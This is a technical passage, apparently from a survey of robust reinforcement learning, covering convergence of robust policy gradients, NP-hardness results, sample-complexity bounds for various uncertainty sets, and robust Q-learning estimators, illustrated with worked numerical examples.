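which is off by at most $\log n/\sigma$ for $n$ states. A larger $\sigma$ makes the approximation more accurate but the function more sharply curved, so the steps must be smaller. With $\sigma$ of order $1/\epsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the same analysis without an adversary. If the gradients have to come from samples of the nominal model, it needs about $\epsilon^{-7}$ samples, because each of the $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds uses about $\epsilon^{-4}$ of them to estimate the robust values.

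In experiments on random problems and the Taxi benchmark, the robust method had a better worst-case return than ordinary policy gradient. On Taxi, it also beat a method that alternates between training the policy and training an adversary. An ordinary method with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$ would have found the same policy, which makes the improvement over ordinary policy gradient less impressive.

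For small norm balls, the closed formulas of Kumar and colleagues can replace the inner loop. In an $L_2$ ball, the worst-case change in the next-state probabilities is the same for every state and action, except that it is scaled by the radius. Once the robust values are known, computing the gradient therefore takes little more work than in the ordinary model.

Li, Lan and Zhao proved in 2022 that mirror descent reaches the best policy for sa-rectangular sets. In its most common form, mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its action value times a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In 2023, Li, Kuhn and Sutter studied non-rectangular sets, for which the inner loop is NP-hard in general (see the section on shared uncertainty).

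### A trap with two kernels

Kitamura, Ghosh and co-authors show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that gradient dominance can fail with only two kernels and three states. In their example, the decision maker wants to minimize cost. Each visit to the state "toll" costs 1, and visits to the other two states are free. The process starts in "left" or "right" with probability 0.45 each and in "toll" with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The following transitions reproduce the costs and gradients in the paper.

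| From | Action | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | Left | Right |
| Left | b | Toll | Left |
| Right | a | Left | Right |
| Right | b | Right | Toll |
| Toll | a or b | Right | Left |

Always choosing a costs 0.1 under either kernel, because the process never returns to the toll, and no policy can cost less. Always choosing b costs 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under either kernel, because the process passes the toll at most once and then stays in one state forever.

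Suppose the decision maker always chooses b and considers a small probability $x$ of choosing a in left and $y$ in right. Under kernel 1, $x$ delays the toll by a step and changes the cost by $-0.04x$, but $y$ sends the process out of the state where it would otherwise stay and back towards the toll, which changes the cost by $+7.33y$. Kernel 2 swaps the two effects. The change in the worst-case cost is the larger of $7.33y-0.04x$ and $7.33x-0.04y$, which is positive whenever $x$ and $y$ are small and not both zero, so always choosing b is a local optimum, although it costs five times as much as always choosing a. The next table shows the cost of choosing a with the same probability in both states.

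| Probability of a | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 0.577 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

A gradient method that starts from b stays close to it. A step on kernel 1 raises $x$ slightly, which makes kernel 2 the worst case. The next step brings $x$ back to zero and raises $y$ slightly, and so on. Kitamura and co-authors prove that for small step sizes $\eta$, no action probability moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

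Each kernel alone satisfies gradient dominance, but the policy change that lowers the cost under one kernel raises it a lot under the other. If we drop the link between the states and let the adversary choose separately for each state and action, the trap disappears. Always choosing b then has a cost of 4.79, and a small shift towards a lowers the cost in both states. Always choosing a still has a cost of 0.1, so dropping the link doesn't weaken the guarantee here, though in general it does.

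The counterexample refutes Wang, Ho and Petrik's claim that every compact uncertainty set satisfies gradient dominance, and with it their outer-loop convergence rate for such sets. Their proof bounded a nonnegative gap by a nonpositive quantity. A 2025 paper on robust safety constraints, also led by Kitamura, made the same claim through a different mistake. It assumed that the smallest improvement implied by any single worst-case gradient equals the smallest implied by any average of them. This fails for slopes of −1 and 1, which each imply a possible improvement, while their average is zero and implies none. Kitamura and co-authors also cite Li, Kuhn and Sutter and the 2024 successor to the double-loop method among the sources of the belief in gradient dominance. The results of Wang and Zou and of Li, Lan and Zhao are unaffected because they concern sa-rectangular sets.

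### Problems that stay hard with exact gradients

When the uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, no polynomial-time algorithm can always escape such traps unless P = NP. Kitamura and co-authors show that, for any fixed discount factor $\gamma$, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is NP-hard for every $\epsilon$ below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this threshold is about 3.6, while total costs range from 0 to 10.

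The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether one assignment of yes-or-no values to a set of variables makes every clause hold. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables, and it holds if at least one of them has its specified value.

Each clause becomes one kernel, which takes the process from the start to that clause's state. The decision maker picks one of the clause's three variables there, moves to that variable's state, and chooses yes or no. A choice that differs from the value that would satisfy the clause incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. All clauses share the variable states, so the policy in a variable's state must work for every clause that contains that variable.

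If an assignment satisfies all clauses, the policy that follows it has zero cost. If none does, any policy defines an assignment that gives each variable the value the policy chooses more often. Some clause fails under this assignment, so at each of that clause's three variables, the policy has probability at least one half of choosing the value that doesn't satisfy the clause. The policy's worst-case cost is then at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$.

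Evaluating a policy is easy here because one can try every kernel on the list. The difficulty therefore lies in optimizing the policy, and exact gradients do not remove it. The same holds for sa-rectangular transitions with linked costs, the other case from the section on shared uncertainty.

### Conditions that restore convergence

Kitamura and co-authors prove gradient dominance, with the same constant $D$ as in the ordinary model, if every state has a positive starting probability and one of two conditions holds for every policy:

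- **The policy has a single worst-case kernel.** Several reward tables may still tie for the worst. This causes no trouble because, for a fixed kernel, the return is linear in the rewards and the number of visits. The condition covers every problem in which only the rewards are uncertain.
- **One worst-case model gives every action its worst value.** An action that improves on the policy under this model also improves on it under every other worst-case model, so the gradients do not conflict. This covers sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets.

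The policy of always running the machine fast illustrates the condition on action values. It has many worst-case kernels, because the breakdown probability at slow speed doesn't affect its return. Among these, the kernel with the highest breakdown probability at slow speed gives both actions their worst value.

Kitamura and co-authors conjecture that all s-rectangular sets satisfy gradient dominance, but this remains an open question. They give an example that satisfies dominance but meets neither condition. Sets with one small $L_2$ budget per state meet the first condition. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, the adversary has exactly one best choice in these sets unless all next-state values are equal, in which case the kernel doesn't affect the action values.

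A modeller can also make the worst-case kernel unique by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the nominal kernel. For convex uncertainty sets that link the states, a large enough penalty on the squared distance achieves this. But a large penalty keeps the adversary close to the nominal kernel, so the resulting policy may offer much less protection than the original set requires.

Under either condition, projected subgradient steps need on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates, the rate that the earlier papers claimed. The ordinary model needs only $\epsilon^{-1}$, and nobody knows whether the robust rate can be improved in general. The full bound for $n$ states and $m$ actions is of order

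$$\frac{m^4n^2}{\epsilon^4\,(1-\gamma)^{18}\,\min_s\mu(s)^4}.$$

For two states, two actions, equal starting probabilities, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound exceeds $10^{21}$ even at $\epsilon=1$. On the machine, five steps were enough. The bound shows that the number of steps is polynomial for these sets, but it gives little indication of the running time in practice.

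| Method | Uncertainty set | Guarantee with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou, subgradient steps | Contamination | Best policy in the limit |
| Wang and Zou, smoothed | Contamination | Order $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps |
| Li, Lan and Zhao, mirror descent | sa-rectangular | Convergence to the best policy |
| Wang, Ho and Petrik, double loop | Every compact set, as claimed | Order $\epsilon^{-4}$ outer steps; refuted for finite lists |
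| Kitamura and co-authors, projected subgradient steps | Sets that meet either condition | Order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps |

### Continuous time

Many physical systems change continuously instead of in steps. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) models the state with a differential equation whose right-hand side is a nominal function plus a correction. The adversary chooses the correction's parameters from a compact set, and the policy minimizes the total cost up to a fixed end time.

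Dividing time into small steps and using common gradient estimators works badly because their variance grows exponentially. One alternative is to solve a second differential equation backwards from the end time. Its solution describes how a small change in the state at each moment would affect the remaining cost, and it gives the gradients for both the policy and the adversary.

With exact gradients, the double-loop version converges linearly, meaning each round shrinks the error by a constant factor. With sampled gradients, it needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to reach an error of $\epsilon$. A single-loop version updates populations of policy and adversary parameters at once, and its error after $K$ steps is of order $1/K$.

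The linear rate is much faster than $\epsilon^{-4}$, but it requires stronger assumptions. Veeravalli and colleagues derive separate dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary from smoothness assumptions and a limit on how much the kernel may differ between the adversary's updates. They note that non-rectangular sets may need a correction, and point to a Frank-Wolfe method by Li and co-authors that converges on such sets with an additional factor in the rate. Veeravalli and colleagues' experiments used control problems with quadratic costs and dynamics described by a neural network. The continuous-time methods clearly outperformed robust gradient methods designed for discrete steps.

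## How much data a robust policy needs

Planning over an uncertainty set requires the nominal model at its centre, and a learner usually has only samples from that model. The sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. In the section on the size of the set, the radius represented uncertainty about the estimates. Here it describes how far the system that will run the policy may differ from the system that supplies the data, as a real robot differs from its simulator. More data gives a more precise estimate of the set's centre but doesn't shrink the set.

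In this section, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

### The plug-in method

The most convenient source of data is a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any chosen state and action. The plug-in method uses it in three steps.

1. Draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair and take the observed frequencies as the estimated kernel.
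2. Build an uncertainty set of the chosen shape and radius around this estimate.
3. Run robust value iteration on the estimated set and return the greedy policy.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this method for sa-rectangular total variation and chi-square sets. Let $\pi^*$ be the best robust policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. Let $v^\pi$ be a policy's robust value on the true set and $\hat v^\pi$ its robust value on the estimated set. Then

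$$v^{\pi^*}-v^{\hat\pi}=\big(v^{\pi^*}-\hat v^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat v^{\pi^*}-\hat v^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat v^{\hat\pi}-v^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero if the learner solves the estimated problem exactly, because $\hat\pi$ is then the best policy for it. Each of the other two brackets compares one policy's robust values under the two uncertainty sets. The proof therefore has to bound how much the worst-case step changes when the observed frequencies $\hat p$ replace the nominal distribution $\bar p$.

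The dual form of the worst case makes this manageable. For a total variation ball of radius $\rho$,

$$\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\min\big(v(s'),\alpha\big)-\rho\,\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}v(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ ranges between the lowest and the highest value. For the earlier example with next-state values 10, 6 and 0, the best cap is $\alpha=10$, and a radius of 0.1 gives $6.8-0.1\times10=5.8$, as before. The penalty term does not contain $\bar p$. Replacing $\bar p$ with $\hat p$ therefore changes the worst case by at most the largest error, over all caps $\alpha$, in an ordinary average of capped values. The adversary chooses among distributions over $n$ states, but the learner only has to estimate averages that depend on a single number.

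These one-step errors add up over the discounted future. Shi and colleagues show that the total is of order $\sqrt{D/((1-\gamma)^2N)}$, where $D$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest robust value of any state. Without an adversary, $D$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the total equal to $\epsilon$ then gives the known requirement for ordinary learning with $n$ states and $m$ actions,

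$$\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}.$$

The usual bounds for averages do not apply directly, because $\hat v^{\hat\pi}$ depends on the same samples as $\hat p$. Shi and colleagues handle this with arguments that leave out part of the data at a time. Earlier upper bounds for robust learning grew with the square of the number of states. For 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, a 2022 bound by Panaganti and Kalathil gives $10^{13}$ samples.

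### Why total variation sets need less data

A total variation adversary can move a fraction $\rho$ of the probability to the least valuable state from anywhere in the process. If $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest robust values, then

$$v_{\max}\le 1+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,v_{\max}+\rho\,v_{\min}\big].$$

Subtracting $v_{\min}$ from both sides, and using the fact that it is not negative, gives $D\le1+\gamma(1-\rho)D$, so $D$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ that is 9.2 instead of 100. The constant risk of landing in the worst state makes the other states more alike, which leaves less variation for sampling error to act on. The requirement becomes

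$$\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 state-action pairs and $\epsilon=1$, this is $10^8$ samples, compared with $10^9$ for ordinary learning. The comparison slightly favors robust learning, because an error of 1 is at least 11% of the gap between the best and worst states in the robust problem, but may be only 1% in the ordinary one. The figures also show only scaling and omit the constant in the proof, which is above two million, so the formal guarantee needs far more data.

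The same rate holds for contamination sets, by a shorter argument. As noted earlier, the robust problem is then equivalent to an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, here 0.891, which takes about 1,300 times fewer samples to learn than an ordinary problem with discount factor $\gamma$. But an error in the easier problem can grow up to 10.9 times larger in the robust value, because the adversary keeps sending the process back to the least valuable state, whose estimated value is also wrong. Offsetting this takes about 119 times as many samples, so the robust problem needs about 10.9 times fewer samples overall.

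No other method can do much better on total variation sets. Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound using two processes that differ only in which of two actions is more likely to lead from a state without reward to one that gives a reward of 1 forever. Both probabilities are slightly above the larger of $\rho$ and $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.04$, the probabilities differ by about 0.001, and telling two such actions apart takes tens of thousands of trials. At this discount factor the lower bound covers only errors up to about 0.05, so the figure of $10^8$ for $\epsilon=1$ comes from the upper bound alone.

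### Why chi-square sets can need more

For chi-square balls, the plug-in method needs at most

$$\frac{nm\,(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

samples. At radii near 1 the lower bound has the same order, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the ordinary requirement. In the example with 1,000 pairs, that is $10^{11}$ samples. For radii below about $(1-\gamma)/4$, the lower bound is the same as for ordinary learning.

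Rare events explain the difference from total variation. Suppose an action has a bad outcome with nominal probability $\bar p$. A total variation adversary can add $\rho$ to this probability, whatever $\bar p$ is, so an error in the estimate of $\bar p$ carries over unchanged to the worst case. A chi-square adversary can raise the probability to

$$\bar p+\sqrt{\rho\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

For $\bar p=0.0001$ and $\rho=1$, this is 0.0101, about a hundred times the nominal probability. The square root is steep near zero, so a small error in the estimate of $\bar p$ produces an error about 51 times larger in the worst-case probability. The learner therefore has to estimate a rare event's probability quite precisely, which hardly matters in ordinary learning.

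### Kullback-Leibler sets and the rarest transition

A Kullback-Leibler adversary also multiplies nominal probabilities, so rare transitions again determine how hard learning is. Panaganti and Kalathil's 2022 upper bound for these sets had a factor of $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Later work removed this factor, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far.

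Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. For a radius $\rho$ up to 1, the plug-in method needs at most the ordinary number of samples times

$$1+\min\Big\{e^{\rho/p_{\min}},\;\frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}},\;\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

For radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\log(1/p_{\min})$, there are processes on which every method needs at least the ordinary number times

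$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\rho\,e^{\rho}}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

The table evaluates both factors at $\gamma=0.99$, where the lower bound applies to errors below about 0.015.

| Smallest positive probability | Radius | Lower bound, relative to ordinary learning | Upper bound, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 11 | 349 |
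| 0.001 | 1 | 272 | 1,101 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,101 |

Robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning if the radius is below both $p_{\min}$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.0001 here. At moderate radii the two bounds can still be far apart. Wang and colleagues ran no simulations to check how much data is actually needed.

When the radius exceeds $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can put all probability on the least valuable next state that the nominal model allows (see the section on shapes). The policy then depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. This is rarely desirable, but it reduces the requirement to $nm/p_{\min}$ samples, whatever the error $\epsilon$. With $p_{\min}=0.001$ and 1,000 state-action pairs, any radius above 6.9 needs about $10^6$ samples. Ten thousand trials of an action have only a 0.0045% chance of missing a next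 state of probability 0.001.

The learner usually does not know $p_{\min}$, so it can't use these bounds to decide when to stop collecting data. A transition that has not occurred in 10,000 trials may be impossible or merely very rare.

### Average reward

All the bounds above grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a server or a power plant, the long-run average reward per step may be a better objective than a discounted sum. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) determined the sample complexity for this objective with total variation sets.

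The bias span now replaces the discount factor in limiting how far an error can spread. It is the most that the starting state can change total reward, measured relative to the long-run average, under an optimal policy. If the machine from the first section always runs fast, its average reward is 8.33 per step. Starting broken instead of working lowers its total reward by exactly one step's average, so its bias span is 8.33. Let $H_0$ be the bias span of the nominal process and $H_\rho$ that of the robust problem, both with rewards between 0 and 1.

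At each step the adversary can misplace at most a fraction $\rho$ of the probability, and misplaced probability costs at most $H_0$ in later reward. The best robust average is therefore at most $\rho H_0$ below the best nominal average. This produces two regimes:

- If $\epsilon$ is larger than about $\rho H_0$, the learner needs $nm\min\{H_0,H_\rho\}/\epsilon^2$ samples. Solving the ordinary problem is already good enough when $H_0$ is the smaller span.
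- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than that, the adversary matters, and the requirement rises to $nm\,\big(\min\{H_0,H_\rho\}+\rho H_\rho^2\big)/\epsilon^2$.

Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, with $\rho=0.05$, $H_0=4$ and $H_\rho=100$, so the regimes meet at an error of about 0.2. Learning a robust policy to an error of 0.25 takes about 64,000 samples, and learning one to an error of 0.1 takes about 50 million. Ordinary learning to an error of 0.1 would take only 400,000.

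The two spans can differ this much because Yang and colleagues allow some state-action pairs to have a radius smaller than $\rho$. If every pair has radius $\rho$, the argument that bounded $D$ above also bounds $H_\rho$ by $1/\rho$, which is 20 here, so the extra term $\rho H_\rho^2$ is at most $H_\rho$.

Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Their method converts the problem into a discounted one with a suitable discount factor, and one version chooses that factor from the data when the spans are unknown. Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of a robust span even for large errors. The result assumes that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the process eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. A process with two separate groups of states that it can never leave violates this assumption.

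### Data that someone else collected

Often the learner has no simulator, only a record of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment histories. Shi and colleagues extend their bounds to such data by assuming that every state-action pair appears in the record with probability at least $\mu_{\min}>0$. In the bounds, $1/\mu_{\min}$ then replaces the number of pairs $nm$.

If 1,000 pairs appear equally often, $1/\mu_{\min}$ is 1,000 and the total variation example still needs $10^8$ records. If the rarest pair makes up one record in a million, the example needs $10^{11}$. People avoid actions they believe to be bad, so real records usually contain few or no examples of some pairs.

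Blanchet and co-authors replaced this condition in 2023 with a weaker one, which requires the data to cover only what the best robust policy would encounter across all the kernels in the set, not just the nominal one. The adversary may steer the process into states that are rare in the system that produced the data, so the data must contain enough visits to those states too.

### Learning by trial and error

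A learner that collects its own data by acting in the training environment cannot choose where it ends up. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, studied this case for episodes with a fixed number of steps $\ell$. In each episode $k$ the learner runs a policy $\pi_k$ from the starting state $s_1$ and then updates it. The robust regret after $K$ episodes is

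$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[v^*(s_1)-v^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big],$$

where both terms are robust values, although the policies run only on the nominal kernel. If the regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average gap shrinks to zero. Because the nominal kernel belongs to the set, a policy's robust value is also a lower limit on its expected return during training.

Lu and colleagues show that without further assumptions, the regret can grow in proportion to $K$ for any learning algorithm. Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In the training environment, the process never leaves the good state. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the learner doesn't know which.

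Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the total variation radius is 0.1. The adversary sends the process from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 and lowers both chances of return by 0.1. The right action in the bad state then guarantees an expected total of 2.79, and the wrong one 2.71. The learner never sees the bad state, so it can only guess, and it loses 0.04 per episode on average. After a million episodes it has lost 40,000 and has no more information about which action is right than at the start. With a generative model, a few samples from the bad state would identify the right action.

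Lu and colleagues call this problem the curse of support shift. It also arises when the bad state is reachable but rare. If the training environment leads there with probability $2^{-\ell}$, the number of episodes the learner needs grows exponentially with $\ell$. For $\ell=50$, it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes to expect a single visit. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls therefore don't avoid the problem, because they still let the adversary make rare transitions more common. Lu and colleagues also report that a 2022 paper by Dong and co-authors misused a lemma, which invalidates its claim that regret could grow as slowly as $\sqrt K$ in such problems.

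Learning becomes possible if the best guaranteed return from some state is exactly zero. The adversary's best choice is then to move probability $\rho$ to that state, and the learner needs no data from there because the return is zero. The worst-case mean equals $1-\rho$ times the lowest mean over distributions that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. These distributions include only next states that the training environment can produce.

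In the earlier example, the next-state values are 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With $\rho=0.1$, the probability of the state with value 6 can rise to 0.444, which gives a mean of 8.22. Multiplying this by 0.9 gives 7.4, the same worst-case mean that the adversary achieved before by moving 0.1 of the probability to a state that the nominal model excludes.

A robot that falls over and earns nothing for the rest of the episode meets this condition. The example with the good and bad states does not, because the process can still recover from the bad state. The assumption therefore excludes problems where the learner must know how to recover from a situation it has never seen. Adding a worthless state that nothing leads to does not change the best policy in an ordinary process, but with a total variation set it changes the problem, because the adversary can send the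 process there.

Under this assumption, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues estimates the kernel from its own visits and computes an upper and a lower estimate of each robust value. It then follows the policy that looks best according to the upper estimates. A bonus that shrinks with the number of visits keeps the upper estimates high for poorly known actions, so the learner tries them. The regret grows like $\sqrt K$, and the algorithm needs on the order of

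$$\min\{\ell,\,1/\rho\}\,\frac{\ell^2nm}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. With 100 steps per episode, 1,000 state-action pairs, $\rho=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is $10^8$ episodes, compared with $10^9$ for ordinary learning. A larger radius again reduces the amount of data needed. The method also applies to inventory control with uncertain demand, where an emergency state that the system cannot leave satisfies the assumption.

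Later work extends these results to other sets and larger problems. *ORVIT* (2025) covers sa-rectangular sets based on any distance in the f-divergence family, which includes total variation, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler, and does not assume the learner already has a policy that explores well. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) treats factor models like those in the section on shared uncertainty. Its method updates the policy gradually, and its regret also grows more slowly than $K$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same notion of regret for problems with too many states to list.

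Even without support shift, the regret cannot grow more slowly than $\sqrt K$ in general. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves this with a one-step game in which the learner must find the best of several actions from noisy rewards. With a single step, the robust problem is at least as hard as the ordinary one, so the known lower bound for ordinary learning applies to it too.

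## Learning without a model: robust Q-learning and function approximation

The plug-in method stores an estimate of the whole kernel, one number for every combination of state, action and next state. Q-learning does without the kernel. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ per state-action pair, an estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$, it moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

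$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],\qquad v(s')=\max_b Q(s',b).$$

A single target can be far off because $s'$ is one random draw, but the average target equals the ordinary Bellman update, so the errors cancel as $\alpha$ shrinks. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the Q-table has 10,000 entries, while the transition kernel has 10 million.

Robust Q-learning must instead converge to $r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$. The learner only has samples from the nominal kernel, and averaging $v(s')$ over those samples does not estimate the worst-case expectation.

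### The bias of a single sample

The earlier action has next-state values 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its worst-case mean over a total variation ball of radius 0.1 is 5.8. Suppose the learner treats each observed next state as its estimate of the distribution and computes the worst case around that. The adversary then moves 0.1 of the probability from the observed state to the worst one, so the three possible draws give 9, 5.4 and 0. Their expected value is 6.12, which is too high by 0.32. More data does not remove this bias, because each estimate has it in expectation. The learner therefore converges to the worst-case mean for a contamination set of radius 0.1 instead of the one for the total variation ball.

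A Kullback-Leibler ball gives a worse result, because a ball centered on a single observed state contains no other distribution, whatever its radius. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, point out that the one-sample target is therefore identical to that of ordinary Q-learning. In the example, this target averages 6.8, while the worst case at radius 0.02 is 6.02. Computing the worst case from two draws at a time lowers the average to 6.41.

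The worst-case mean is a convex function of the nominal distribution, so by Jensen's inequality its estimate from sampled frequencies is always biased upward. The learner therefore gets less protection than the radius is meant to provide.

### Contamination sets

For contamination sets the problem disappears, because the worst-case mean is linear in the nominal distribution. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the target

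$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[(1-R)\,v(s')+R\min_{x}v(x)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the radius and the minimum runs over all states. The learner can read this minimum from its own table, so one observed transition is enough.

In the machine example, $R=0.25$ raises the breakdown probability for fast from the estimated 0.2 to $0.75\times0.2+0.25=0.4$, the worst value the data allow. Suppose the current values are 80 for the working state and 72 for the broken one. The target for fast is 80.2 if the machine keeps working and 74.8 if it breaks. Weighted by the estimated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these targets average 79.12, the same as the exact update with a breakdown probability of 0.4.

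The same $R$ raises the breakdown probability for slow to 0.2875, far above its limit of 0.1, and the learner keeps running fast. As shown earlier, a common contamination radius only shortens the horizon, but the update allows a different radius for each action. With $R=0.25$ for fast and $R=0.053$ for slow, the learner converges to the robust choice of running slow.

Wang and Zou's method stores no more than ordinary Q-learning and learns from a single trajectory. For an error of $\epsilon$, with costs between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of

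$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\rm mix}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

transitions, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time that the trajectory spends at the least visited state-action pair and $t_{\rm mix}$ measures how quickly the process forgets its starting state. This matches a known bound for ordinary Q-learning. An earlier method, from *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), replaced the uncertainty set with one that does not depend on the nominal kernel. According to Wang and Zou, it converges only under a strict condition on the discount factor, which rules out values close to 1.

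Robust and ordinary Q-learning were both trained in a corrupted simulator that sometimes jumped to a random state, then tested on the uncorrupted system. On the small FrozenLake and CartPole benchmarks, robust Q-learning earned much more reward than the ordinary version, and the gap grew with the corruption. On the Taxi benchmark, it also beat a method that trains an adversary alongside the policy. That test favoured robust Q-learning, because the environment jumped to the state with the lowest learned value, which is the disturbance that a contamination set describes.

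The total variation ball is more conservative than the contamination set of the same radius. The ball contains that set and so gives the adversary more options, which is why its worst-case mean in the example is 5.8 rather than 6.12. Wang and Zou note the containment but mistakenly conclude that the ball is less conservative.

Contamination sets work less well with neural networks. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested contamination versions of two standard deep learning algorithms and found that they had difficulty learning a robust policy. A plausible cause is that the set lets the adversary move the agent to states that no real disturbance could produce. The paper removes implausible next states from the set and trains a second, pessimistic agent to find the worst of those that remain. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement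 Learning* (2026) still uses contamination sets, combining their Q-learning target with a transformer network.

### Batches of random size

Liu and colleagues remove the bias for Kullback-Leibler balls with a randomized multilevel estimator, which needs a simulator.

1. Pick a random level $N$, which equals $n$ with probability $p_n=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and draw $2^{N+1}$ next states.
2. Compute the worst-case mean from the whole batch, and from each half of it separately.
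3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch results from the whole-batch result, divide by $p_N$, and add the value of the first next state drawn.

Let $f_k$ be the average worst-case mean computed from $k$ draws. The correction at level $n$ averages $f_{2^{n+1}}-f_{2^n}$, and dividing it by $p_n$ cancels the probability of picking that level. The expected result is then $f_1+(f_2-f_1)+(f_4-f_2)+\dots$, which converges to the exact worst case. In the example, the sum starts at 6.8, the first correction averages $-0.39$, and the limit is 6.02.

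The expected batch size is $\sum_n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n2^{n+1}$, which is infinite for $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$ and equals six draws for $\varepsilon=0.6$. The proof of Liu and colleagues covers only $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$. If the corrections typically halve from one level to the next, the variance is finite for $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac34$, so values of $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$ give both a finite variance and a finite expected batch size.

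The test problem was a shop that holds up to ten goods, with demand drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. The ordinary policy orders up to 8 goods when the stock is 2 or less. The robust policy orders up to 7 when the stock is 4 or less, and it had lower costs in the bad cases where demand concentrated around 5 to 7. The algorithm used a very large number of draws for a problem with eleven states, about 3.0 million at $\varepsilon=0.49$ and 0.8 million at $\varepsilon=0.6$. The second value is outside the range of the proof, but it led to the same policy.

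*A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) redesigned the estimator so that the expected batch size is constant. The resulting bound on the total number of samples, in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, is of order

$$\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\,p_{\min}^6\,\rho^4}.$$

With a smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ of 0.05 and a radius $\rho$ of 0.1, the last two factors multiply to $6.4\times10^{11}$. The bound also grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary Q-learning. The bound's size is therefore due more to the method of proof than to the amount of data the algorithm needs.

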